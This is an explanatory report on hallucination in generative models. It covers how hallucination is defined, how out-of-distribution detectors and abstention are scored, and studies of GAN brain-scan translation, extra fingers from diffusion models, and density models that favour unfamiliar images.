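# Hallucination in generative models, and whether similarity thresholds or abstention can detect unfamiliar queries

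## Hallucination, unfamiliar inputs and how a detector is scored

In artificial intelligence, a hallucination is output that looks plausible but is not supported by the model's input, its reference data or the facts. For example, a chatbot may give the date of a treaty that nobody ever signed, or a program that sharpens blurred brain scans may add a fold of tissue that the patient does not have. Engineers have tried many remedies, including two simple ones, similarity thresholds and abstention. A similarity threshold flags new queries or answers that are too different from stored data. Abstention lets the system decline to answer.

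Similarity thresholds and abstention are most attractive if a model makes most of its errors on unfamiliar inputs. Sometimes it does, but a detector of unfamiliar inputs doesn't necessarily detect wrong outputs.

### How generative models produce output

Rathkopf (2025), in *Hallucination, reliability, and the role of generative AI in science*, defines a generative model as a machine-learning system that produces complex data structures which follow the patterns of its training data without merely copying it. Unlike a classifier, which picks one label from a short list, a generative model produces a complex structure such as an image, protein or essay, so it has vastly more possible outputs. By Rathkopf's count, a 12-megapixel colour image can take about 10^86,000,000 forms. No training set covers more than a tiny fraction of these possibilities, so many outputs fall where the data gave little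 guidance.

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of two neural networks. The generator turns a list of random numbers, or sometimes an input image, into a picture. The discriminator receives a mix of real and generated pictures and scores how real each one looks. As the two train against each other, the discriminator gets better at telling real pictures from generated ones, and the generator gets better at producing pictures that the discriminator scores as real. After training, engineers usually keep only the generator. This training rewards pictures for looking real, so if a picture must also be true of a particular patient or place, the designers have to build in that requirement separately.

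To train a diffusion model, a program gradually adds random noise to a real image until only noise remains, and a network learns to undo the steps. To make a new image, the program starts with fresh noise and applies the network repeatedly. *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (2026) explains that this approach is appealing because many small corrections are far easier to learn than one large one. It also describes diffusion models for text.

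Most language models instead split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The program picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Training raises the probability of the token that came next in the training documents.

None of these designs has a built-in way to give no answer. The generator of a GAN maps every input to some picture, and a diffusion model produces an image whatever noise it starts with. A language model's probabilities add up to one at every step, so it always produces some token. It can output "I don't know", but that string competes with all the others for probability. Developers can make it likelier through training, or they can add a separate component that decides whether to answer. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective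 Prediction in Language Models* (2026) gives the standard form of the second option, which pairs the predictor f with a selector g that equals 1 if the system should answer and 0 if it should abstain. The selector usually computes an uncertainty score s(x) for the query x and lets the answer through if s(x) is no higher than a cut-off τ. The method therefore depends on s(x) being high when the answer is wrong.

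### From enlarged faces to false statements

The word "hallucination" originally described something researchers wanted. In *Hallucinating Faces*, Baker and Kanade (2000) presented a program, designed with surveillance footage in mind, that enlarged tiny pictures of faces by up to eight times in each direction. They described the additional pixels as "in effect, hallucinated," and tested the program on portraits they had shrunk themselves. For each pixel, the program searched a set of training faces for the one whose coarse structure at that spot was closest to the input, and copied the fine detail from that face. It then solved for an image that fitted both the copied detail and the original pixels.

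This worked well on faces. With about 5,000 training samples, the program almost never did worse than ordinary smooth interpolation. Baker and Kanade also tried it on 50 miscellaneous pictures, mostly of outdoor scenes, and it did worse than interpolation on those. The program had no step for rejecting landscapes, so it looked up the nearest face for them too.

In language research, "hallucination" came to mean a fault. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the change. Machine translation researchers used the word for translations unrelated to the source sentence. Summarisation researchers used it for passages that the document did not support, even if they happened to be true. As language models grew more capable, researchers extended it to any fluent statement that is factually wrong, and lately to the actions of AI agents, such as a step that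 ignores what the agent has just observed.

Some people criticize the metaphor of hallucination. Rathkopf points out that generative models do not perceive anything, so they cannot misperceive, but he keeps the word because it is already in common use. People also disagree about whether "guess" would be a better word for chatbots.

### Three working definitions

Studies of hallucination measure at least three different things under the one name.

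The first definition treats a hallucination as output outside the range of real data. Rathkopf quotes a formal version from work on diffusion models, in which hallucinations are all outputs x with q(x) ≤ ε, where q(x) is the probability density that the model assigns to x and ε is a small cut-off. The usual example is a photorealistic hand with six fingers. This definition is convenient because it can be applied without knowing what the correct picture would have been. But Rathkopf objects that in science an output in the gap between known clusters may be an error or a discovery, and the density alone is not enough to tell which. The definition also misses any picture that looks entirely normal but shows the wrong thing.

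The second definition compares the output with a correct reference. In *Hallucination Detection in Virtually-Stained Histology*, Oh, Falahkheirkhah and colleagues (2024) study GANs that take an image of unstained tissue and generate an image of how it would look after staining with a laboratory dye. They define a hallucination as a divergence between the generated image and the real stained image of the same tissue, according to some similarity measure. Some of these errors are obvious, but others fall well within the range of real stained tissue and can be detected only by comparing them with the reference.

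Kim, Tregidgo and colleagues (2025) draw a related distinction in *HalluGen* for programs that restore degraded images. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the measurement, so a computer can find it by degrading the restored image again and comparing the result with the input. An extrinsic hallucination agrees with the measurement but is still wrong, and finding it requires the true image or expert knowledge. When Kim and colleagues asked two experts to mark the hallucinated patches in 50 images, their agreement had a kappa of 0.30, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect; the usual minimum is 0.60. Such labels may therefore be unreliable, including those that researchers use to score detectors.

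Under the third definition, a hallucination is a statement that its sources or the facts do not support. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) gives the example of a model asked who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*. The answer "Charles Dickens" contradicts the reference. If the model answers correctly but adds that the author finished the manuscript in 1797, which the reference does not mention, that detail is unsupported, though it may be true.

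Whether an output counts as a hallucination depends on the source it is checked against. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a passage states that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, but a model asked where he lives answers that he is fictional and has no real address. A researcher in summarisation would call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while a researcher in general question answering would not, because it is true. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) instead uses the model's training data as the source, so a correct claim passes if it appears anywhere in that data, even if the article under discussion does not contain it.

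Liu and colleagues propose that every study should state its reference world, the part of that world the model can see, and which source takes precedence when sources conflict. An output counts as a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false in that world. A claim that nobody can check counts as unknown, so their rule is narrower than the summarisation rule unless one stipulates that the document is complete. A method that "cuts hallucinations by 40%" under one definition may therefore do nothing under another.

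### Familiar and unfamiliar inputs

Data are in-distribution if they come from the same kind of source as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if they do not. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021) note in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* that machine-learning models are commonly built on the assumption that inputs will be in-distribution, but in practice they receive all kinds of inputs. A classifier can then label something it was never trained on with high confidence. It is poorly calibrated on such inputs, meaning that its stated confidence does not match how often it is right.

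OOD data vary in how much they differ from the training data. In *DisCoPatch* (2025), near-OOD images differ slightly in subject from the training images, while far-OOD images differ in both subject and type of picture. *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025) lists a collection of wildlife photographs as near-OOD and handwritten digits as far-OOD for a model trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs.

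The boundary between in-distribution and OOD inputs also depends on what the detector is meant to catch. *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (Cai, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of detectors for network-shaped data such as molecules and payment records, shows how the same item can receive either label. An item from a known category but a new source is in-distribution if the aim is to catch new categories, and OOD if the aim is to catch new sources.

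A detector measures unfamiliarity as a distance, usually between embeddings, the lists of numbers a network uses to represent images or texts. Salehi and colleagues warn that the space in which distance is measured matters, because two pictures can be close pixel by pixel but far apart in a learned representation. A common score is the nearest-neighbour distance, measured from the new item's embedding to that of its k-th closest stored example.

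None of this yet mentions whether the output is any good. The tissue-staining GAN can illustrate all four combinations:

| | Right output | Wrong output |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar input** | An ordinary tissue patch, much like the training patches, yields an image that matches the real stain. | An equally ordinary patch yields a realistic image that shows one tissue feature where the real slide has another. |
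| **Unfamiliar input** | A patch from a hospital that supplied no training data yields an image that matches the real stain. | A patch with a disease absent from the training data yields an image of healthy tissue. |

A distance between inputs sorts cases by how familiar the input is, which is the row of this table, but the pathologist needs to know whether the output is hallucinated, which is the column. The difference would hardly matter if nearly all cases fell in the top left and bottom right cells, but Oh and colleagues conclude that OOD status is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for hallucination.

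### Threshold, detection rate and false alarms

A detector gives each item a score S, with higher values for more suspect items, and flags the item if S exceeds a threshold τ. The bad items may be OOD inputs or unsupported answers, depending on the study. The detection rate is the share of bad items that the detector flags, P(S > τ | bad). The false-alarm rate is the share of good items that it flags, P(S > τ | good). Lowering τ raises both rates, so each is hard to interpret without the other.

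Many papers avoid picking a threshold and report the AUROC, the area under the curve that plots detection rate against false-alarm rate as the threshold moves. Cai and colleagues define it equivalently as the probability that a randomly drawn bad item scores higher than a randomly drawn good one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

A deployed system needs a single threshold, and a detector with a high AUROC can still miss many unfamiliar inputs at that threshold. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, tested a well-known detector called ODIN on an image classifier trained on small photographs in ten categories. They set the threshold so that 5% of familiar images raised a false alarm. At that setting, ODIN missed 4.3% of the images from one unfamiliar collection,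 11.4% from a second and 50.9% from a third, which consisted of house numbers. Its AUROC on the house numbers was still 0.90.

Plain accuracy can mislead even more. Sinha (2025), in *The Semantic Illusion*, reports a detector with 91.6% accuracy on a set of machine-written biographies. But 92% of those biographies contained hallucinations, so flagging every text would have scored slightly better. The detector wrongly flagged half of the texts without hallucinations.

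A system that never answers makes no errors, so abstention has to be measured separately. The answer rate is the share of all queries on which the system does not abstain. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) reports it together with the error rate among the answers given. With C correct answers and E errors on N questions, the answer rate is (C + E)/N and the error rate is E/(C + E), which is undefined if the system always abstains. A single score can hide the trade-off between answering more and making fewer errors. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) notes that overall accuracy counts an abstention as a wrong answer, while the overall hallucination rate counts it as a correct one. A chatbot that abstains often can therefore score poorly on accuracy and very well on hallucination rate.

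### Two terms with opposite meanings

Researchers do not agree on which class is "positive". In *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026), a false positive is an OOD item that the detector accepts as familiar. In *What Information Matters?* (2026), it is a familiar item that the detector flags as OOD. Both works report FPR95, the false-positive rate when the true-positive rate is 95%, but their figures measure different things. If FPR95 is 30%, a detector scored under the first definition catches 70% of OOD items and wrongly flags 5% of familiar ones, while a detector scored under the second catches 95% of OOD items and wrongly flags 30% of familiar ones. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found this mismatch across the literature, along with papers that never state which definition they use.

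"Coverage" is also ambiguous. In work on abstention, it usually means the share of queries that the system answers, but Sinha uses it for the share of hallucinations that the detector catches. A system that flags and withholds every answer has 0% coverage by the first definition and 100% by the second.

From here on, this report uses the following definitions and converts figures from papers that use other conventions. A false alarm is a good item that the detector flags. The detection rate is the share of bad items that it flags, and the answer rate is the share of queries that get an answer.

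### Why most flags can be wrong

Most of a detector's flags can be wrong even when its error rates are respectable. Suppose a chatbot receives 1,000 queries and would give unsupported answers to 50 of them. The detector catches 70% of those 50, or 35, but also flags 5% of the other 950, which adds about 48 false alarms. Only about 42% of its roughly 83 flags are correct.

False alarms outnumber correct flags because bad queries are scarce, and a small share of many good queries is more than a large share of a few bad ones. If 500 of the 1,000 queries were bad, the same detector would catch 350 and raise 25 false alarms, so 93% of its flags would be right. If only 5 were bad, about 7% would be right. The AUROC would be identical in all three cases, since it compares one bad item with one good item, regardless of how many there are of each. *What Information Matters?* warns that the AUROC can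 look too optimistic when OOD items are rare. Many test sets contain roughly equal numbers of bad and good items, unlike most real streams of queries.

Whether a precision of 42% is acceptable depends on how the flags are used. They are a poor basis for concluding that an answer is unsupported, because they are wrong more often than right. They seem better suited to triggering abstention. If the chatbot withholds every flagged answer, it still answers about 92% of the queries, and the share of unsupported answers among those it gives falls from 5% to 1.6%. However, it withholds 48 supported answers along with 35 unsupported ones, and it still gives 15 unsupported answers.

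## Image generators that add tumours and extra fingers

In *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation*, Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018) trained networks to turn one kind of brain scan into another. Some of the networks added tumours to scans of healthy brains, and others removed real tumours from scans. In *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*, Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024) investigated why diffusion models draw hands with too many fingers. An added tumour is harder to spot than an extra finger because it may look just like a real one. Later research has confirmed parts of both studies and weakened others.

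### Turning one brain scan into another

An MRI scanner can image the same slice of brain under several settings, each of which gives the tissues a different pattern of light and dark. Doctors often want scans from more than one setting, but some scans go missing. *GAN-Based Cross-Modality Brain MRI Synthesis* (Kiani Kalejahi, Danishvar and Rajabi, 2026) lists patient movement, lack of time and differing protocols among the reasons. A network that could generate the missing scan from an available one would be useful.

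Cohen and colleagues studied translation from a setting called Flair to one called T1. Let a be a Flair slice, b a real T1 slice and f the network that translates Flair into T1. The discriminator D estimates the probability that a picture is a real T1 scan. CycleGAN, a popular design for image translation, also has a network g that translates T1 back into Flair. The table gives the four training objectives that Cohen and colleagues compared, where E is the average over the training images.

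| Method | The discriminator maximises | The translator minimises |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GAN | E[log D(b)] + E[log(1 − D(f(a)))] | E[−log D(f(a))] |
| CycleGAN | the same | E[−log D(f(a)) + ‖g(f(a)) − a‖₁] |
| Conditional GAN | E[log D(b, a)] + E[log(1 − D(f(a), a))] | E[−log D(f(a), a)] |
| L1 | no discriminator | E‖f(a) − b‖₁ |

In the first row, the loss depends on whether the set of outputs resembles the set of real T1 scans, which is what "distribution matching" means. It does not depend on whether each output f(a) matches its input a. The discriminator receives only T1 pictures, so a convincing picture of somebody else's brain would score as well as the right one.

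### Why the loss rewards a false diagnosis

Suppose that half of the Flair slices show a tumour, but only 10% of the T1 slices in the training data do. An accurate translator would produce tumours in half of its outputs. Suppose also that the discriminator receives equal numbers of real and generated pictures, and that the presence of a tumour is the only clue to which ones are generated.

Of 100 real and 100 generated pictures, 10 real and 50 generated ones then show a tumour. The best estimate of the probability that a picture with a tumour is real is 10/60, or about 0.17. For a healthy picture it is 90/140, or about 0.64. The translator's loss, −log D(f(a)), is therefore about 1.79 on a picture with a tumour and 0.44 on a healthy one. If the translator paints healthy tissue over a tumour, its loss on that picture falls by about 1.35.

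The incentive disappears only when 10% of the outputs show tumours, because the discriminator's best estimate is then 1/2 for both kinds of picture. *Data Synthesis and Adversarial Networks* (Osuala, Kushibar and colleagues, 2022), a review of GANs in cancer imaging, describes the same end point for GANs in general, where the generated pictures follow the distribution of the real ones and the discriminator outputs 1/2 for everything. Real training runs may not settle there, but the loss pushes them in that direction. In this example, the loss favours a translator that erases the tumour from 40 slices in every 100 over one that makes no mistakes. If 90% of the T1 slices had tumours, the loss would favour a translator that adds them.

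The network f can hide a tumour and still satisfy CycleGAN's second term, which requires the reverse network g to recover the original Flair slice from the translated one. The reverse network could hardly restore a tumour that f had erased without trace, but f can produce a T1 picture that looks healthy and encode the tumour in small variations of the pixels, from which g reconstructs it. The discriminator then receives a plausible healthy brain, and the second term is close to zero. Cohen and colleagues cite earlier work on CycleGANs that encode information in this way.

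The cycle term could miss added or removed tumours even without a hidden code, because it only measures whether the round trip ends where it began. If f turned every tumour slice into a healthy one and every healthy slice into one with a tumour, and g did the reverse, the round trip would be perfect. If half of the slices on both sides had tumours, the outputs would also contain the right proportion of them.

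The conditional GAN is better protected because its discriminator receives the Flair slice along with the T1 slice. The real pairs never combine a Flair slice showing a tumour with a healthy T1 slice, so the discriminator can learn to reject that combination. Unlike CycleGAN, the conditional GAN requires scans of the same patients under both settings. Cohen and colleagues argue that some bias remains, since the discriminator may devote more or less of its capacity to tumours depending on how common they are in the training data.

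The L1 loss measures the pixel-by-pixel difference between the output and the correct T1 slice. None of its terms depends on the overall share of tumours.

### The 33 translation models

To test the argument, Cohen and colleagues took 1,700 slices, half healthy and half with tumours, from the synthetic scans in BRATS2013, a public brain-tumour dataset. They used 1,400 slices to build training sets and held out 300 for testing, of which 53% had tumours. They trained 33 models, 11 each for CycleGAN, the conditional GAN and L1, varying the share of tumour slices in the T1 training data from 0% to 100%.

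For CycleGAN, tumour slices always made up 50% of the Flair training data, while their share of the T1 data varied. The other two methods need matched pairs, so the share of tumour slices changed in both the Flair and T1 data. Cohen and colleagues used a small image classifier with about 80% accuracy, rather than a doctor, to determine whether each translated slice showed a tumour. They also measured the average pixel error against the true T1 slice.

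CycleGAN changed the diagnosis most. The more tumours its T1 training data contained, the more of the same 300 test slices came out with tumours, according to the classifier. The conditional GAN's diagnoses varied less, but its pixel error changed with the training mix. In example images from both GANs, a tumour appears and grows as the share of tumours in the training data rises. This happened even in some slices that the classifier labelled correctly for all 33 models, so an image with a correct label could still be wrong.

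The L1 models showed the least bias, except that the model trained on 0% tumours had a high error when translating slices with tumours. The model trained on 100% tumours handled healthy slices well. Cohen and colleagues suggest that this is because a slice with a tumour also contains plenty of healthy tissue to learn from.

The classifier is the design's weak point. At 80% accuracy, it would misclassify about 60 of the 300 slices, so its tumour count for any single model is rough. The trend across the 11 CycleGANs is more convincing because the same classifier judged translations of the same slices each time. The extreme mixes are also unlike most real datasets, and Cohen and colleagues call their opening illustration a "caricature".

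At 0% tumours, both the L1 model and the CycleGAN failed on slices with tumours, but a similarity threshold would have been more likely to detect the L1 model's failure. The L1 model's training data contained no tumours in either kind of scan, so the input was unfamiliar and a check on inputs might have flagged it. Half of the CycleGAN's Flair training slices contained tumours, so such an input was ordinary for that model. Comparing its output with the T1 training data would not have helped either, because the training data showed only healthy brains and the incorrect output also showed a healthy brain.

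### How serious the problem is with ordinary data

Cohen and colleagues recommended that doctors not interpret translated images directly, but they did not object to using the images as extra training data for other programs. *Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of AI-driven MRI Motion Artifact Detection and Correction* cites their 2018 study and lists distribution-matching objectives and limited or biased data among the causes of hallucination.

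Few hospitals would train a model with tumour-free T1 scans and then use it on cancer patients, and the damage seems to be milder with more balanced data. Kiani Kalejahi and colleagues translated T1 scans into T2 scans, using 1,113 scans from a later edition of the same brain-tumour collection. Their unpaired CycleGAN drew its T1 and T2 slices from different patients in the same training group, so there was no deliberate mismatch in the share of tumours. It scored 0.82 to 0.85 on a structural similarity measure where 1 means identical, compared with 0.90 to 0.92 for a CycleGAN trained on matched pairs and 0.93 to 0.95 for a diffusion model. The unpaired model also occasionally smoothed over subtle lesions. A small lesion takes up few pixels, so a model can lose one and still have a high average score.

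Matched pairs do not remove the problem entirely. In *Simulating dynamic tumor contrast enhancement in breast MRI*, a conditional GAN predicts how a breast scan would look after an injection of contrast agent, which makes tumours brighter. The GAN brightened some regions that did not brighten in the real scans, and it brightened some tumours only partly. In one patient, the real scan suggested a core of dead tissue inside the tumour, but the generated scan did not show it. The core was not clearly visible in the scan taken before the injection, so the network had little information from which to predict it.

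The most reassuring results come from *Downstream evaluation of synthetic AI-generated T1-weighted contrast-enhanced MR images*, which studied glioma, a type of brain tumour. The generated scans did not visibly exaggerate or shrink the lesions, but they changed some subtle details inside them. Overall, it appeared that doctors would not have graded the tumours differently.

The conflict between realism and accuracy persists in newer systems. *MedShift* (2025) compares several methods for translating X-ray images. CycleGAN-Turbo, a newer relative of CycleGAN, scored best on measures of similarity to the target distribution, but its outputs were less anatomically accurate and contained spurious features. An additional loss term meant to preserve structure did not have the expected effect. Hierarchy Flow preserved the anatomy very well, mostly because it changed the images so little that it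 barely translated them. The argument from distribution matching therefore still holds, but how much harm distribution matching does depends heavily on the data and on what else constrains the output.

### Samples that fall between the real ones

Aithal and colleagues studied a different kind of error, in which a model generates output outside the range of real data. Most of their diffusion models were unconditional, meaning they received no scan, prompt or other input, so a detector would have no query to check for familiarity.

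Aithal and colleagues' simplest example uses single numbers instead of pictures. They trained a model on 50,000 numbers drawn from three narrow bell curves with peaks, or modes, at 1, 2 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 0.05. A value of 1.5 is ten standard deviations from the nearest mode, so it should practically never occur. Yet when they drew 100 million samples from the trained model, some fell in the gaps between the curves. They called this mode interpolation.

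The cause is the function the network has to learn. A diffusion model relies on the score function, the gradient of the log probability density, ∇ log p(x), which gives the direction in which values become more probable and how steeply. Near a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the score is −(x − μ)/σ². At 1.45 the nearest mode is 1, so the score is −0.45/0.0025 = −180, a strong push down towards 1. At 1.55 the nearest mode is 2, so the score is +180, an equally strong push up towards 2. The true score therefore jumps from −180 to +180 as x moves from 1.45 to 1.55.

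The network learned a smoother curve, which passes gradually from the downward push to the upward one. Around the midpoint the learned push is too weak, so a sample that drifts there late in denoising can get stuck between the modes. To check this explanation, Aithal and colleagues replaced the network with the true score function, which they could calculate exactly for this example, and the interpolated samples disappeared.

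Interpolated samples became rarer with more training data, more denoising steps, and greater distance between modes. When Aithal and colleagues moved the third mode from 3 to 4, far fewer samples landed between 2 and 4 than between 1 and 2. In a second experiment, with 25 modes arranged in a square grid, the model interpolated between nearest neighbours but not along the diagonals.

### From simple shapes to hands

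Next they trained a model on small black-and-white pictures with three columns. A triangle could appear in the first column, a square in the second and a pentagon in the third, each with a probability of one half. No training picture contained the same shape twice, but about 5% of the generated pictures did.

Interpolation between pixels can't explain this, because averaging two pictures with one square each would produce two faint squares rather than two crisp ones. Aithal and colleagues argue that the interpolation happens in the network's internal representation. They plotted that representation in two dimensions and found pictures with a square near the top in one region, pictures with a square near the bottom in another, and pictures with two squares in between. This fits their account, but it is weaker evidence than the experiment with the true score function, because reducing a representation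 to two dimensions can distort distances.

Aithal and colleagues trained a model on 5,000 photographs from a collection that shows the hands of 190 people against a white background. Some of the generated hands had missing fingers, and others had six to eight. The hands in the training photographs were large and in full view, which counts against the popular explanation that image generators draw hands badly because hands in ordinary photographs are small and partly hidden. The true score function for photographs of hands is unknown, so they could not repeat their decisive check, and they present mode interpolation as a hypothesis for extra fingers.

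Mode interpolation is not always a fault, because a user who asks for a new combination of features wants a picture from between the modes. *Mitigating Diffusion Model Hallucinations with Dynamic Guidance* (2025) points out that researchers had already observed it in generative models, and that some deliberately steer diffusion models towards combinations missing from the training data.

### Detecting hallucinations by trajectory variance

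The same account suggested a detector. At every denoising step t, the network's output implies a prediction of the finished picture, x̂₀(t). For a good sample, this prediction should settle down well before the end. For a sample caught between two modes, it should keep shifting, because a small change in position alters which mode the network favours. Aithal and colleagues therefore measured how much the prediction varied between two chosen steps, T₁ and T₂:

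Hal(x) = (1/|T₂ − T₁|) × Σ (x̂₀(t) − mean of x̂₀)²

The sum covers the steps in the window, and a high value marks a sample as suspect. Computing this score requires no reference image or stored examples.

Aithal and colleagues report that filtering with the score removed over 95% of the hallucinations in the synthetic data while keeping 96% of the good samples. It removed 95% and kept 98% in the three-mode example; the corresponding figures were 96% and 95% on the grid, and 95% and 95% on the shapes. They also used the score to filter one model's pictures before training the next model on them. Without such a filter, the share of impossible shape pictures grew exponentially from one generation to the next.

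The score was clearly less accurate on hands. Aithal and colleagues labelled about 130 generated hands by eye, 88 with five fingers and 40 with too many or too few. The score removed 80% of the bad hands and kept 81% of the good ones, so on these pictures it would catch 32 bad hands and wrongly discard about 17 good ones.

That may be acceptable for a program that makes pictures, because it can discard a suspect hand and draw another. Abstention is a bigger problem when the output is a particular patient's scan. The larger concern is that the test depends on choosing the right steps, as Aithal and colleagues acknowledge. They used the last 15 steps for the three-mode example, but steps 850 down to 700 out of 1,000 for the shapes.

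### Retests on other pictures

Sobieski, Tivnan and colleagues (2026), in *Local Intrinsic Dimension Unveils Hallucinations in Diffusion Models*, tested trajectory variance on five kinds of generated image, using the window that gave the best results for each. Trajectory variance again separated good hands from bad ones well, but on the other four kinds it was not much better than guessing.

They compared it with two scores of their own. The first adds small random changes to the starting noise, generates the picture again 32 times and measures how much the results differ. The second estimates the local intrinsic dimension, which is roughly the number of independent ways a picture can vary and still be one the model would produce. In their account, a hallucination occurs where the model's pictures can vary in ways that real data do not, such as in the number of fingers on a hand. The table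 gives the AUROC of all three scores.

| Generated images | Trajectory variance | Changes to the starting noise | Local intrinsic dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal faces | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| Human faces | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Simple shapes | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.61 |

The result for shapes is the most surprising, because Aithal and colleagues had removed 95% of the hallucinations on the same kind of picture. But the experiments differed. Sobieski and colleagues counted any shape in the wrong column as a hallucination, and about 26% of their pictures contained hallucinations, compared with about 5% in the original. Their best window ran from roughly step 222 down to step 63 of 1,000, compared with 850 to 700 in the original. It isn't clear which of these differences matters most, but a test that depends so much on the set-up is hard to rely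 on with a new model. The newer scores do better in most cases, but an AUROC between 0.57 and 0.67 is still poor.

Local intrinsic dimension has been more useful for preventing errors than for detecting them. Sobieski and colleagues nudged images towards a lower dimension near the end of denoising, and the share of hands in which human judges found errors fell from 29.3% to 9.0%. The error rate fell from 8.2% to 4.2% for human faces and from 6.9% to 5.9% for animal faces, though the drop for animal faces could be chance.

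They also tried the method on Stable Diffusion XL, a large text-to-image model, with a prompt they chose because it produced bad hands. The error rate fell from 77.1% to 53.1% in a small trial of 64 images. No single setting worked for every image. Sobieski and colleagues suggest that a normal hand in front of an elaborate background may have the same local intrinsic dimension as a six-fingered hand in front of a plain one. If so, no fixed threshold on that score could separate good images from bad ones across all the subjects a general image generator can draw.

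Tian, Jin and colleagues had tried something similar a year earlier in *RODS* (2025). Their method examines the neighbourhood of the current sample at each step and flags places where the score function changes abruptly. They reported that it detected over 70% of hallucinated samples and corrected over 25%. In the comparison by Sobieski and colleagues, the better of its two versions reduced the rate of bad hands only from 29.3% to 25.8%.

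More denoising steps don't always reduce errors. In *Counting Hallucinations in Diffusion Models*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained models on 5,050 photographs of hands and counted the fingers in the output. Depending on the sampling method, 11% to 16% of the generated hands were clear enough to count but had the wrong number of fingers. With one fast sampler, going from 25 steps to 100 reduced errors on simple shapes from 3.5% to 2.3%, as Aithal and colleagues would have predicted. On hands, it raised errors from 13.0% to 14.6%, even though fewer hands were blurred or deformed. A slow sampler with 1,000 steps had the lowest error rate on both shapes and hands. Fu and colleagues found similar trends in Stable Diffusion 3.5.

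If 13% of generated hands had the wrong number of fingers, and a hand detector caught 80% of them but also flagged 19% of the other hands, only about 39% of its flags would be correct.

### Which errors are visible in the picture

An extra finger is a hallucination that viewers can spot from the picture alone, because it lies outside the real data. An added tumour is harder to spot. It is a hallucination because this patient doesn't have one, but many real T1 scans contain tumours, so the picture alone gives no reason for suspicion. The better the GAN matches its target data, the less suspicious its images look. The translator has trained against the discriminator, which makes the discriminator a questionable detector (see the case of the tissue-staining GAN).

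Experts may not even notice that a scan is artificial. In *Generative adversarial networks-based Image-to-Image translation allows tumor consistency prediction*, two neuroradiologists looked at a mix of real and GAN-generated scans of pituitary tumours. They labelled 19.3% of the generated scans as synthetic, but also 16.7% of the real ones, so they could hardly tell the two kinds apart. This shows only that the generated scans looked real, and a realistic scan can still be wrong.

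More information helps in detecting these errors. In the experiment by Cohen and colleagues, a doctor who had the Flair slice next to the translated T1 slice might well notice that a tumour had disappeared. Kim and colleagues automated this kind of comparison for restored brain scans. They created realistic errors, which two experts could distinguish from ordinary restorations only 50.5% of the time, and trained a network to detect them using both the restored image and the original low-quality scan. The network's AUROC was 0.91 for errors that contradicted the original scan and 0.77 for errors consistent with it. On the output of real restoration programs, it was 0.73.

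A detector that has the correct image for comparison can still fail if it measures distance in the wrong way. Kim and colleagues also tested LPIPS, a widely used measure that compares two images using a neural network's features. Even with the true scan as the reference, its AUROC was about 0.5. LPIPS averages differences over the whole image, so a small false structure barely changes the result.

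Extra fingers raise a similar difficulty, even though they are visible. Fu and colleagues trained a detector on 2,000 generated hands with marked fingertips, and it counted fingers with over 99% accuracy, but it is useful only for an error that somebody has already thought of. The Fréchet inception distance, a common general-purpose measure, compares the features of a whole set of generated pictures with those of real ones, and lower values are supposed to mean better pictures. When Fu and colleagues trained a model to generate an outline of each hand along with the photograph, wrong finger counts fell from 16.0% to 9.7% with one of the samplers, but the distance rose from 23.4 to 32.1.

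## Image density models that prefer unfamiliar pictures

Some generative models, called density models, can compute a picture's likelihood p(x), the probability density that the model assigns to the picture x. A simple way to detect unfamiliar pictures is to train a density model on familiar ones, then flag any new picture whose likelihood falls below a threshold. This method needs no labels and no examples of unfamiliar data. But Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that density models can assign higher likelihoods to unfamiliar pictures than to familiar ones.

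### House numbers that outscore photographs

Nalisnick and colleagues trained models on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs of dogs, horses, trucks and the like. They then computed likelihoods for new CIFAR-10 photographs and for pictures from SVHN, a collection of house numbers. Every picture in both collections consists of 3,072 numbers, three colour values for each of 32 × 32 pixels.

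They tested three types of model:

- A flow is an invertible function f that turns a picture into a list of 3,072 numbers, which should look like random draws from a bell curve. Its log-likelihood is log p(x) = log p_Z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|, where p_Z is the bell-curve density and the last term corrects for how much f stretches the space around x. The main flow in the study was Glow.
- PixelCNN predicts each colour value from the ones before it and multiplies the probabilities: p(x) = ∏ p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁).
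- A variational autoencoder, or VAE, encodes a picture as a list of hidden variables and reconstructs it from them. Its likelihood can only be approximated.

The usual unit is bits per dimension, −log₂ p(x)/3,072, so a lower figure means a higher likelihood. The figure is also roughly the number of bits per colour value that a compression program based on the model would use to store the picture.

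Glow needed 3.464 bits per dimension for new CIFAR-10 photographs but only 2.389 for images of house numbers, a difference of about 3,300 bits per picture, or a factor of 2^3,300 in likelihood. Nalisnick and colleagues plotted the results for PixelCNN and the VAE instead of listing averages, and those plots also show higher likelihoods for house numbers. Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh later measured 3.12 bits per dimension for photographs and 2.13 for house numbers with their own PixelCNN (*On the Out-of-distribution Generalization of Probabilistic Image Modelling*, 2021).

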